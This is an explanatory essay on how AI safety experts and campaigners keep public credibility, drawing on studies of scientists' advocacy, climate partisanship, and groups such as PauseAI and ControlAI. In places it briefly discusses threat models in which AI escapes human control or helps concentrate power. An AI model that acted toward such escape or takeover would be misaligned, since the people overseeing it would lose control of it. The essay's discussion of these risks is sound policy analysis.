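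The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. It leaves readers to decide which error is worse. The contributors also disagree among themselves. Kapoor and Bommasani, who were among the writers, and Narayanan, an adviser, all doubt that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was also an adviser, takes the risk of extinction seriously.

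The 2026 edition covers less than the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and so dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They explain that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies cover the broader concerns. AI ethics advocates can reasonably object that the report, which governments initiated, no longer covers several of their main concerns. But Bengio and colleagues state the restriction and their reasons in the opening pages, so readers can see how they chose which risks to cover.

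The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Yoshua Bengio co-chaired its first report, released in July 2026, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Mila, the research institute he founded. He also leads the International AI Safety Report and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Sceptics therefore have a reason to check whether the two reports treat evidence against his views fairly. But neither report is stealth advocacy, because his views are public and he had to work with people who do not share them.

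Readers sometimes miss that a report makes no recommendations. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the 2026 edition calls for strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats. The mistake is easy to make because a reader who wants less harm will take "this measure reduces harm" as advice to adopt it. Bengio raised an alarm without choosing a policy when he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

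A committee's advice also depends on who sits on it and how closely they keep to their task. Roussos reports that the British government's scientific advisory group on Covid-19 consisted almost entirely of epidemiologists, doctors and biomedical scientists. Its advice focused on physical health, at first exclusively. In another case, scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency had to assess whether a pesticide was safe, but they also considered which alternatives would remain after a ban and how it would affect later decisions. These were sensible questions, but nobody had asked the scientists to judge the policy.

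### Personal estimates from AI company staff

Evan Hubinger was speaking for himself when he put the risk of extinction above 10%, beginning the estimate with "I personally think". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he rated the risk from existing models as low. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, backed Coxon too, after stating that he was not speaking for the company. Marks added that more senior employees are more concerned.

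In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) accepts that AI poses serious risks but objects to the figure given by Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. He argues that most people will assume a percentage from someone in that position is an expert estimate based on evidence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also points out that Hubinger left college only in 2019. He wants people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong without giving numbers.

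Gold is right about where such numbers come from, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes a description of them as a "gut feeling". But an expert who says "serious risk" without a number relies on the same judgement and job title. Listeners also learn less, because "serious" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in two, and they can't compare that with their own threshold for action.

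Other researchers have given estimates close to Hubinger's. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be, since they may all have been persuaded by the same arguments. It is better for experts to explain how they arrived at a number than to stay silent. "I would guess 10%, I have no data that could settle it, and some of my colleagues say 1%" is harder to mistake for a measurement. Hubinger's "personally" helped show that the figure was a judgment, but a headline writer can easily drop the word.

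### When AI companies ask for regulation

Staff of AI companies also face the charge that their warnings serve their employers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed a plan for regulation from Anthropic's chief executive as "regulatory capture", which occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Some rules favour large companies. Suppose the tests in the bill cost $5 million per model. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. If the start-up gave up, the large company might gain more from having one less competitor than it spent on the test. The bill's exemption for companies that spend little on training removes most of this advantage. Critics of a company's proposal can therefore look for fixed costs and exemptions instead of guessing at motives.

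Companies also have a financial reason to impress investors. According to Nolan, when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported target valuation approaching $2 trillion, and OpenAI at one above $1 trillion. A claim that a product could end the world implies that the product is powerful. But the same claim could bring restrictions that reduce the company's value, so it is unclear whether frightening people is profitable. American companies must also tell prospective shareholders about the risks they face, so they have a legal reason to mention dangers that their marketing departments might prefer to omit.

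Executives at both companies reply that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when such a model does not. Their argument also suits companies that want to keep building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and favoured binding rules that might make every company move at a more considered pace. Such rules would slow OpenAI down, but they would also protect it from being overtaken.

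In Roussos's account, Philip Kitcher distinguishes people who ask whether the evidence is strong enough, given the harm a mistake could do, from people who accept a conclusion because it will make them money. Only the second practice is plainly wrong. Liora Salter similarly distinguishes interests from bias, by which she means practices such as falsifying data or strategically omitting key facts. An interest is a reason to check someone's claims for bias, but not evidence that the claims are false. This applies equally to investors who fund campaigns against regulation and would profit from light rules.

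The public seems to care about motives. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) summarises research showing that people tend to distrust communicators who seem self-interested and may trust them more when they speak against their own interests. It also cites a finding that people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones. If this holds for AI, the public would probably find Coxon more credible after he left Anthropic than while he worked there, even if he made the same claims.

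### Experiments on policy advocacy

According to Roussos, W. E. B. Du Bois thought the public would support science and act on its results only if it trusted scientists to seek nothing but the truth. Many scientists still fear that advocacy would damage that trust. Messling, Lu and van Eck interviewed 47 climate scientists about such concerns for *Advocacy* (2025). *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 29% of scientists engaged in advocacy and 58% were willing to do so.

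John Kotcher and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They asked 1,235 Americans (Krisch, *The Science of Science Advocacy*) to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post came in six versions. According to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, Wilson described new evidence in one version and discussed the risks and benefits of several policies in another. In others he called for action in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

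Only the nuclear version of the post reduced Wilson's credibility. The other versions did no noticeable harm to him or to scientists in general. But only about 206 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small loss. Participants considered all the posts more scientific than political, and none of the posts mentioned a party. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the findings but warned in a commentary that scientists should not mistake them for a "green light" to say anything.

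Beall and colleagues tested whether the effect of advocacy on an expert's credibility depends on the policy or the topic. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 Americans part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either gave only information or added a mild or controversial proposal. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to have an annual flu shot.

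The flu-shot law lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with information alone. The strong proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and those on marijuana and climate change made no clear difference. None of the mild proposals clearly lowered his credibility, and those on severe weather and climate change raised it. The researchers later found errors in their cleaned data but reported in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) that the significant results held. The credibility scale was also mislabelled, with eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, though everyone saw the same scale. In a pre-test, people had rated the flu-shot law the most controversial of the four strong proposals. Perhaps advocating a policy lowers a scientist's credibility only when the policy is very unpopular with part of the audience.

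Opinion surveys suggest that the public accepts advocacy in principle. *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021) found that 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. People considered a hypothetical scientist who did so to be less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to act in society's interest.

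In the most recent of these experiments, in January 2025, van Sebille and colleagues collected usable answers from 996 respondents who had read one of two versions of a text about replacing tiles with plants in Dutch gardens. Both versions named a fictional professor, Ben van Weel, as the writer. In the neutral version, he explained how greenery cools cities. In the other, he added that the government should do more to encourage green gardens, told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Half of each group saw a bar chart and half saw a photograph.

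Readers rated the advocate slightly more credible, with average scores in the four groups between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The difference was statistically clear only when the researchers pooled the chart and photograph groups, and it came mainly from qualities such as sensitivity. Overall, the advocate's readers felt no more called to change their gardens. The result may owe as much to his personal story as to his advocacy, because the researchers changed both at once.

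Advocacy also had a small polarising effect. Compared with the neutral version, it improved van Weel's credibility more among people who worried about climate change, and tended to reduce it among people who worried least. Garden tiles are not a very controversial subject, and van Sebille and colleagues expect that advocacy on a more controversial one might do harm.

### Experiments on party politics

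Experiments on party politics have found much larger losses. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a position on at least one of five political topics, compared with 7% of ordinary American users. They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. The table shows how each kind of academic compared with a politically neutral one.

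| Political posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The main results held up in a second sample of 2,000 Americans. On average, people found academics less credible the stronger their posts were on either side, but the ratings differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning academics about equally and distrusted Republican-leaning ones, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics. A group of 135 journalists, many of them liberals, rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic academics only 5% less credible. The 5% difference could be due to chance.

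Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the scientific journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who favoured either Biden or Trump.

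Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. Both drops are large compared with the usual spread of people's answers, which is what a standard deviation measures. Biden supporters rated the journal 0.11 and 0.05 higher, and the second gain could be due to chance. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

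The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about it reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points. It also reduced their trust in American scientists in general, who had nothing to do with the endorsement, though by a smaller amount.

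### Subject or party

One simple way to reconcile these results is that experts lose little credibility when they advocate within their own subject and more when they express general political views. The 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues tended to make a similar distinction, considering opinions within their expertise more acceptable than opinions on unrelated topics.

The experiments support only part of this reading. Beall and colleagues presented Dr Wilson as a public health expert in the flu articles, so the flu-shot law was within his subject, and he still lost credibility over it. *Nature*'s endorsement dealt largely with Trump's handling of the pandemic and his attitude to science, which are fairly close to a scientific journal's expertise. Alabrese and colleagues also ran a task in which all the academics were economists. Sharing research on a politically charged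 subject was enough to make them less credible to Republicans who disliked its implications, and a left-leaning political signal reduced their credibility further.

A better explanation of the evidence is that experts lose credibility with people who see them as supporting the other side, and that staying within their subject helps mainly because it often avoids giving that impression. Dr Wilson could support cuts in emissions from coal without mentioning a party, while *Nature* named a candidate. This explanation also accounts for the small polarising effect in the Dutch experiment, although it relies on comparing separate studies with different audiences and measures. Alabrese and colleagues varied the academics' fields and found no significant difference in their credibility. But none of these experiments varied whether experts spoke within or outside their subject, so the relative importance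 of subject and party is uncertain.

None of these experiments featured an AI researcher. They dealt with climate scientists, public health experts, economists and academics in general, and most of the fictional advocates were men employed by universities. The people who warn about AI often work for the companies whose products worry them, and they make predictions that no one can check yet. Both differences might make them less credible than Dr Wilson. But the public may also think they know things about unreleased models that no outsider could. A review, *Climate Advocacy and Activism by Scientists*, concludes that even within climate science the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political setting.

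AI researchers can probably support a testing law without losing much trust, as long as their audience does not associate the law with a rival party. Endorsing a candidate is much riskier. A researcher might still think the election important enough to justify an endorsement, but they would probably lose readers on the other side, and Zhang's results suggest they may persuade hardly anyone.

### Stating one's values openly

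Credibility is how much people trust an expert, which can differ from how much they should. A successful stealth advocate would be rated credible in all these experiments, because readers would mistake the advocacy for neutral science. Some philosophers therefore want scientists to be open about their values instead of trying to be free of them. Roussos describes one such view, associated with Kitcher, as replacing neutrality with transparency.

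Some evidence suggests that the effect of persuasion on trust depends on what the audience expects. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public and others to believe that they mostly want to persuade it. A persuasive message reduced trust among people who expected information but increased it among people who expected persuasion. Van Sebille and colleagues take this to mean that scientists who are open about their motives avoid losing trust. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the researchers changed what people believed about scientists in general, and the speaker did not disclose any motives.

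Zhang similarly found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. Being open in advance might therefore soften the reaction. But some people who expected the endorsement may already have distrusted the journal and had less trust to lose.

Openness can also reduce trust. In the experiments by Alabrese and colleagues, politically neutral academics were the most credible, so a partisan who hides their views will often be trusted more than one who admits them. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the most honest speakers at a disadvantage. An organiser can reduce this problem by requiring the same disclosure from everyone. At its public meeting, the library could ask both the safety campaigner and the lobbyist to state who pays them and what they want the legislature to do. Neither would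 have to name a party, since residents would learn little from that about whether the tests work, and it might turn half of them away.

Readers may overlook a disclosure or not know what to do with it. Professor van Weel wrote "As a scientist, I believe" before giving his opinion on government policy, yet fewer than 40% of his readers agreed that his personal views had shaped the text. Even a reader who notices that an expert owns shares in an AI company cannot tell how far, or in which direction, to adjust the expert's 5% risk estimate, because the shares could tempt the expert to exaggerate the product's power or to play down its dangers.

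A disclosure is most useful when it concerns a particular judgement. Ana, for example, could state her 1% threshold along with her 5% estimate. A resident who would act only above 10%, as Ben would, could then accept her estimate but reject her recommendation. "I care about future generations" is also a statement of values, but the resident can't learn from it which part of the argument depends on those values.

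This kind of openness is a workable substitute for neutrality in aim when it comes from campaigners or company employees, who never owed the public that neutrality. It is not enough for a library. If the librarians printed "We support this bill" at the top of their explainer, residents who oppose the bill would know the library's position but would still be paying for the other side's leaflet. The librarians can use disclosure for the experts they quote. They could print an estimate from someone at an AI company, with the employer's name beside it, next to one from a researcher with no stake in the industry.

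## Keeping AI safety apart from other political causes

Experts seem to lose trust mainly among people who think the experts support the other political side. Some AI safety advocates therefore believe they should not share their opinions on any other issue, such as housing or immigration. This approach is called single-issue advocacy. Its followers try to stay nonpartisan, but their aim is not neutral because they still want their cause to win.

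### The argument for a single cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, begins with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an Asteroid Deflection Institute. She also tweets prolifically about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how real the asteroid is if she has attention left for zoning, and they will start to see the asteroid as just another political cause.

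The essayist does not want AI safety advocates to stay out of politics, which would be impossible for people who ask governments to regulate rich companies and sign treaties with rivals. The essay calls the positions that their aim requires "load-bearing" politics. Examples are licensing, treaties and compute governance, which means control over the chips used to build AI. Everything else is "hobby" politics, including opinions on the Middle East, feminism and whether San Francisco should build more housing. The argument has four premises:

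1. Advocates need support from people of all political views to prevent AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity.
2. An advocate who takes a side on another issue loses credibility with people who disagree.
3. The rest of the movement shares that loss.
4. Opinions on other issues do little or nothing to make AI safer.

Advocates should therefore take the positions their aim requires "and not one take more".

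The experiments on scientists' political expression support the second premise, at least for strongly partisan opinions, and the study of *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden gives some support to the third. Opinions on zoning, which divides both parties, might do less damage. An objection to the fourth premise is that an opinion also attracts people who share it, but in the *Nature* study these gains were far smaller than the losses.

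The separate claim in the astronomer's story, that a second cause makes people doubt an advocate's sincerity, is less convincing. A commenter on the essay gave the example of Richard Stallman, a free software campaigner who posts about many other subjects, including climate change almost every day, and who plainly believes that climate change threatens humanity's existence. The essayist replied that Stallman communicated so badly that he often harmed his own causes, but that is a complaint about his communication more than about the number of his causes.

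The essay proposes three rules. Organisations should be formally nonpartisan and endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety. The more public a person's role is, the more private they should keep their other causes. The movement should deliberately cultivate supporters on both the left and the right.

The exception for endorsements could undo much of the first rule. *Eric Neyman's Shortform* encouraged people concerned about AI safety to consider donating to two congressional candidates, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, a New York bill on AI safety, so a donor could choose him for that reason alone. But both candidates are Democrats, and a Republican who sees only a list of donations can't tell whether they were made for AI safety or to support the other party.

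Silence can also mislead the audience. If alignment researchers, few of whom are conservative, all stopped tweeting about other causes, the field would look more politically balanced than it is.

### How climate change became partisan

The essay argues that a campaign against extinction could become partisan even though almost everyone would rather not die. Climate campaigners had an equally universal message, and Americans still split along party lines. The essay gives three reasons for the split. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened industries that spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the issue as left-wing. The remedies resembled what the left already wanted. Activists also took up so many other causes that persuadable Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

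The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, reviews the evidence that Democrats and Republicans have split over climate change. They held similar beliefs about it before 1997, when governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. From 2000 to 2017, the gap between the shares of each party who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 to 49 percentage points. In a 2024 survey cited in *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, 93% of liberal Democrats thought clean energy should be a high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 26% of conservative Republicans.

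Merkley and Stecula doubt that industry caused this by misleading the public directly. Between 1984 and 2014, people and groups who denied climate science appeared in at most a quarter of news articles on the subject. Industry groups expressed denial in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the Kyoto debate. Politicians went from appearing in about a quarter of the coverage around Kyoto to over half in 2014. Democrats almost always endorsed climate science or action. Republican messages were mixed, and fewer than 20% of them cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency. In 2007, the year after Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change.

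In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) say they think many Republicans became sceptical of climate science because Democrats so visibly supported it. They compared nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage from the same years and found that messages from Democratic politicians were associated with greater scepticism among Republicans. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans also expressed more doubt about climate science after learning that Democratic politicians endorsed it.

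Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If distrust of science were the only cause, the news should have had a similar effect on both subjects.

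Industry may still have done much of the damage. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and libertarian think tanks prepared the arguments that sceptics used. He adds that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist with caveats, so a count of appearances can understate the influence of denial. Merkley and Stecula themselves accept that the denial campaign may have influenced Republican politicians. If so, industry could have reached Republican voters through those politicians.

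A third account is that environmentalism became partisan because of environmentalists' choice of allies. Jeffrey Heninger wrote a history of this shift for the research group AI Impacts. According to the summary in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. This neglect and several flawed attempts at legislation gave fossil fuel companies the chance to ally with Republicans. Heninger concludes in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that partisanship was avoidable and made laws harder to pass without making the cause more popular.

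This history is contested. A critic who wrote a mock peer review, *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, would have recommended rejecting Heninger's report. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a study of eight countries, found that political orientation predicted belief in human-caused climate change much better than education did. The choices of American environmentalists can't easily explain divisions in other countries. The study also found that politicians were more divided than citizens. This is consistent with voters following their leaders, but the comparison can't show who influenced whom.

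A commenter on the 2026 essay called its account of climate politics too simple to be useful. Many right-wing movements have some environmentalist aims, and the commenter read a poll as showing that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action. The commenter expects AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right. A movement that had recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still split that way over a treaty with China.

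This research mostly concerns who delivered the climate message. None of it measured how often climate activists spoke about other causes, or whether Republicans minded. Gore, a former Democratic vice president, would still have been the movement's best-known spokesman even if no environmentalist had ever mentioned another issue. The history therefore supports the essay's third rule, to find champions in both parties, much better than it supports the rule about keeping quiet on other causes.

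### When concentrated power is part of the danger

Another commenter on the essay wants AI safety advocates to worry much more about power, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI will probably kill everyone by first creating an extreme imbalance of power between people, such as a dictatorship, which then turns into something worse.
2. Alignment research can contribute to this by making AI obey a powerful few, and so can laws and treaties that restrict AI to those few.
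3. People who want to prevent the deaths must therefore oppose concentrated power.

Someone can accept the commenter's argument and still follow the essay's rule of including "only what the aim requires." If the commenter is right, the aim requires opposing concentrated power, and an advocate who stays silent about it has left out part of the cause. Advocates therefore can't use the rule to exclude anything until they agree on how the disaster would happen.

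The first premise is a forecast that many AI safety advocates reject. Those who expect an AI system to escape everyone's control, including its owner's, have less reason to care who owns it. But the commenter's argument only requires dictatorship to be a likely enough route to disaster, not the most likely one. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper also treats power as central, and begins an essay with Pratyusha Kalluri's advice to "ask how it shifts power" instead of whether AI is good or fair.

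The conclusion gives advocates a reason to care who can command the most capable models and who can keep those people in check, but it doesn't commit them to a view on inheritance tax, even though wealth is a kind of power too. The commenter also thinks the movement should shift towards the left, but this doesn't follow either, since right-wing populists distrust large technology companies too.

According to a third commenter, many people in the movement see their various causes as one, or trace them all to a root problem such as people's failure to coordinate. That reasoning could extend to almost any political dispute, since almost all of them involve a failure to coordinate. Advocates can test a position by listing the steps by which it would make AI safer. A zoning reform, for example, will annoy its opponents straight away, but if it makes AI safer only when four independent things happen,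 each with a 50% chance, it will help about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

### Six hard cases

The table shows how the distinction applies to six issues for people who fear different things. The entries are inferences from each fear, not positions any group has announced.

| Issue | Loss of control | Misuse by criminals or hostile states | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Load-bearing if they slow development | Load-bearing | Load-bearing, but they could help one country dominate |
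| Military use | Load-bearing if AI acts without human approval | Load-bearing | Load-bearing |
| Job loss | Hobby, though useful for winning support | Hobby | Load-bearing if workers lose their bargaining power |
| Surveillance | Mostly hobby | Depends on who is watching whom | Load-bearing |
| Data centres | Load-bearing if fewer of them means slower AI | Mostly hobby | Load-bearing if a few companies own them |
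| Child safety | Hobby | Load-bearing | Mostly hobby |

The essay lists export controls among the issues AI safety advocates cannot avoid, but people support them for incompatible reasons. Someone who wants America to build superintelligence first could vote for the same limit on chip sales as someone who wants nobody to build it. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI, rejects the first reason. Its *Communication Strategy* tells supporters to present the issue as "humanity vs AI" and not as a contest between the United States and China. PauseAI values the concentrated supply chain for chips because it would make an international agreement easier to enforce. An advocate who defends export controls as a way to beat China may help get them passed but also make a halt harder to agree on.

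Advocates who fear loss of control need a view on whether military AI should be allowed to choose targets without human approval, but not on which side deserves to win a war. These questions are hard to separate in practice. If a campaigner criticises one army's targeting software during a war, the army's supporters will probably take it as criticism of their cause. The campaigner can reduce this problem by naming both armies and applying the same standard to each.

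*The current AI strategic landscape* names job loss as the event most likely to mobilise the public. Job loss is therefore useful to a campaign against extinction even if preventing it isn't part of the campaign's aim, a case that doesn't fit clearly into either of the essay's two categories. For people who fear concentrated power, job loss is part of the danger itself, because rulers and companies have less reason to listen to workers they no longer need.

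Some advocates want governments to monitor companies that train very large models, while others fear governments that can monitor everyone. Even a position that is essential to the argument for AI safety can lose a campaign too much support. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators support a bill requiring safety tests, and 12 of the 55 also favour face recognition for the police. If the bill's campaigners denounce face recognition and half of those 12 withdraw, the bill has 49 supporters and fails. Campaigners who think surveillance is the greater threat may accept that loss, but others would leave the subject to another group.

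A moratorium on data centres would slow AI down whatever its supporters' motives, so it could be important to someone who doesn't care about local water supplies. But Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI safety advocates and wider anti-AI groups have trouble agreeing about water use. An advocate can support the moratorium without endorsing every claim made for it, though that distinction is difficult to convey in the slogans of a joint protest.

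AI-made images of child abuse are a present example of the misuse that some people fear from AI, but people who fear only loss of control could treat them as a separate cause. A campaigner who fears only loss of control and takes up child safety because it is popular should be ready to say so, for the same reasons that stealth advocacy is wrong among scientists.

### How campaign groups draw the line

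PauseAI's published values include "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", which means that members may worry about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy as long as they all want a pause. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, and that it must avoid the kind of polarisation seen over climate change "at all costs".

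PauseAI's rules forbid partisan politics, and its communication strategy says, "We don’t have opinions on things outside of AI." Yet the strategy covers job loss, surveillance, misinformation and deepfakes, on the grounds that more powerful AI will make all of them worse. It also recommends approaching unions, whose members' jobs are at risk. The rule allows this because each subject involves AI, so it excludes fewer political disputes than it seems to. A campaigner may say that AI threatens jobs but not what the government should do about unemployment, which union members will probably ask about.

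PauseAI also forbids "tactical self-censorship", meaning hiding how worried one is, or which policies one thinks necessary, for fear of losing credibility. A campaigner can follow both this rule and the one against partisan politics by speaking frankly about AI and saying nothing about issues such as immigration. The organisations that left every specific risk out of their joint submission to the UN did the opposite by keeping quiet about their own cause.

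PauseAI's aim already covers concentrated power. The group wants to halt AI development until people know how to do it safely "and under democratic control". A company that built perfectly obedient AI and answered to nobody would fail the second condition, so PauseAI can object to it without adding another cause.

ControlAI, another campaign group, keeps to a narrower message. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that people warned the group that its approach was risky and advised it to focus on "current issues". It kept talking about extinction and superintelligence instead. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign for binding regulation. This shows that many politicians will listen to a narrow message about extinction, but a broader message might have done as well or better, since nobody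 tried one on a comparable group. Lawmakers can also support a campaign without giving up much for it. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that visible short-term safety benefits can help sustain work on extinction, which would count in favour of addressing some of those current issues.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. He thinks arguments about loss of control are too complicated to hold one together, so it would have to draw on people's worries about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. Those worries have more political appeal than the original cause, so in his view they would probably displace it and leave "an everything bagel of populist commitments".

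Leicht thinks message discipline would not prevent this, because the useful policies keep changing with the technology and AI safety therefore has no stable demand. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Its leaders would struggle to justify a new one to members who had joined for the old one, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling.

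This argument is stronger against detailed rules than against a simple goal. PauseAI's demand for a halt "until we know how to do it safely" does not specify a model or an amount of computing power, so it has not gone out of date in the same way. But the simple goal leaves legislators to work out the details, and Leicht warns that politicians can satisfy a vague public demand for regulation with a law that does little for safety.

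Leicht also thinks a movement would damage two things AI safety already has. One is public support that politicians regard as genuine. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits the result to opposition that seemed to come from ordinary conservatives and was voiced by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety funders had been paying to organise those conservatives, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed their opposition as astroturfing (paid campaigning disguised as a spontaneous movement). Politicians might then have ignored even the people nobody had organised.

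Experts can also lose credibility because few people know the field well enough to tell a careful policy researcher from a protester who exaggerates, so opponents can blame each for the other's mistakes. Research on environmental protest suggests that moderate groups can benefit from radical ones when the public sees the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that this would happen in AI safety, where the same funders may support both kinds of group.

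But there is evidence that unpopular protests can help a cause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads and were unpopular. Social Change Lab's research credits them with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups to change policy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, however, argues that campaigners have done harm by sounding the alarm before they had a broad coalition.

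Leicht recommends small organisations that each speak for a particular group on a particular issue, instead of a movement. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against AI-made child abuse material. Other organisations could represent workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. This approach keeps causes apart by giving each its own organisation, rather than by asking individuals to be quiet, as the 2026 essay does.

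This plan's weakness is that it could lead to the astroturfing Leicht warns about. Leicht sees an advantage in the public not identifying the small groups as mainly safety organisations. But if the groups took money from donors whose real concern was extinction, and did not say so, an opponent who found out could use this to discredit them. The plan is honest only if the groups disclose who funds them and would make the same demands without that money.

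### The UK institute's change of name and remit

Governments also decide which harms to group together. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. It notes that many researchers and organisations instead define the field by catastrophes that future systems might cause. Britain began with a definition close to the first.

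In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for early tests: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Matt Clifford, who had worked on that year's AI Safety Summit, told a House of Commons committee that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk.

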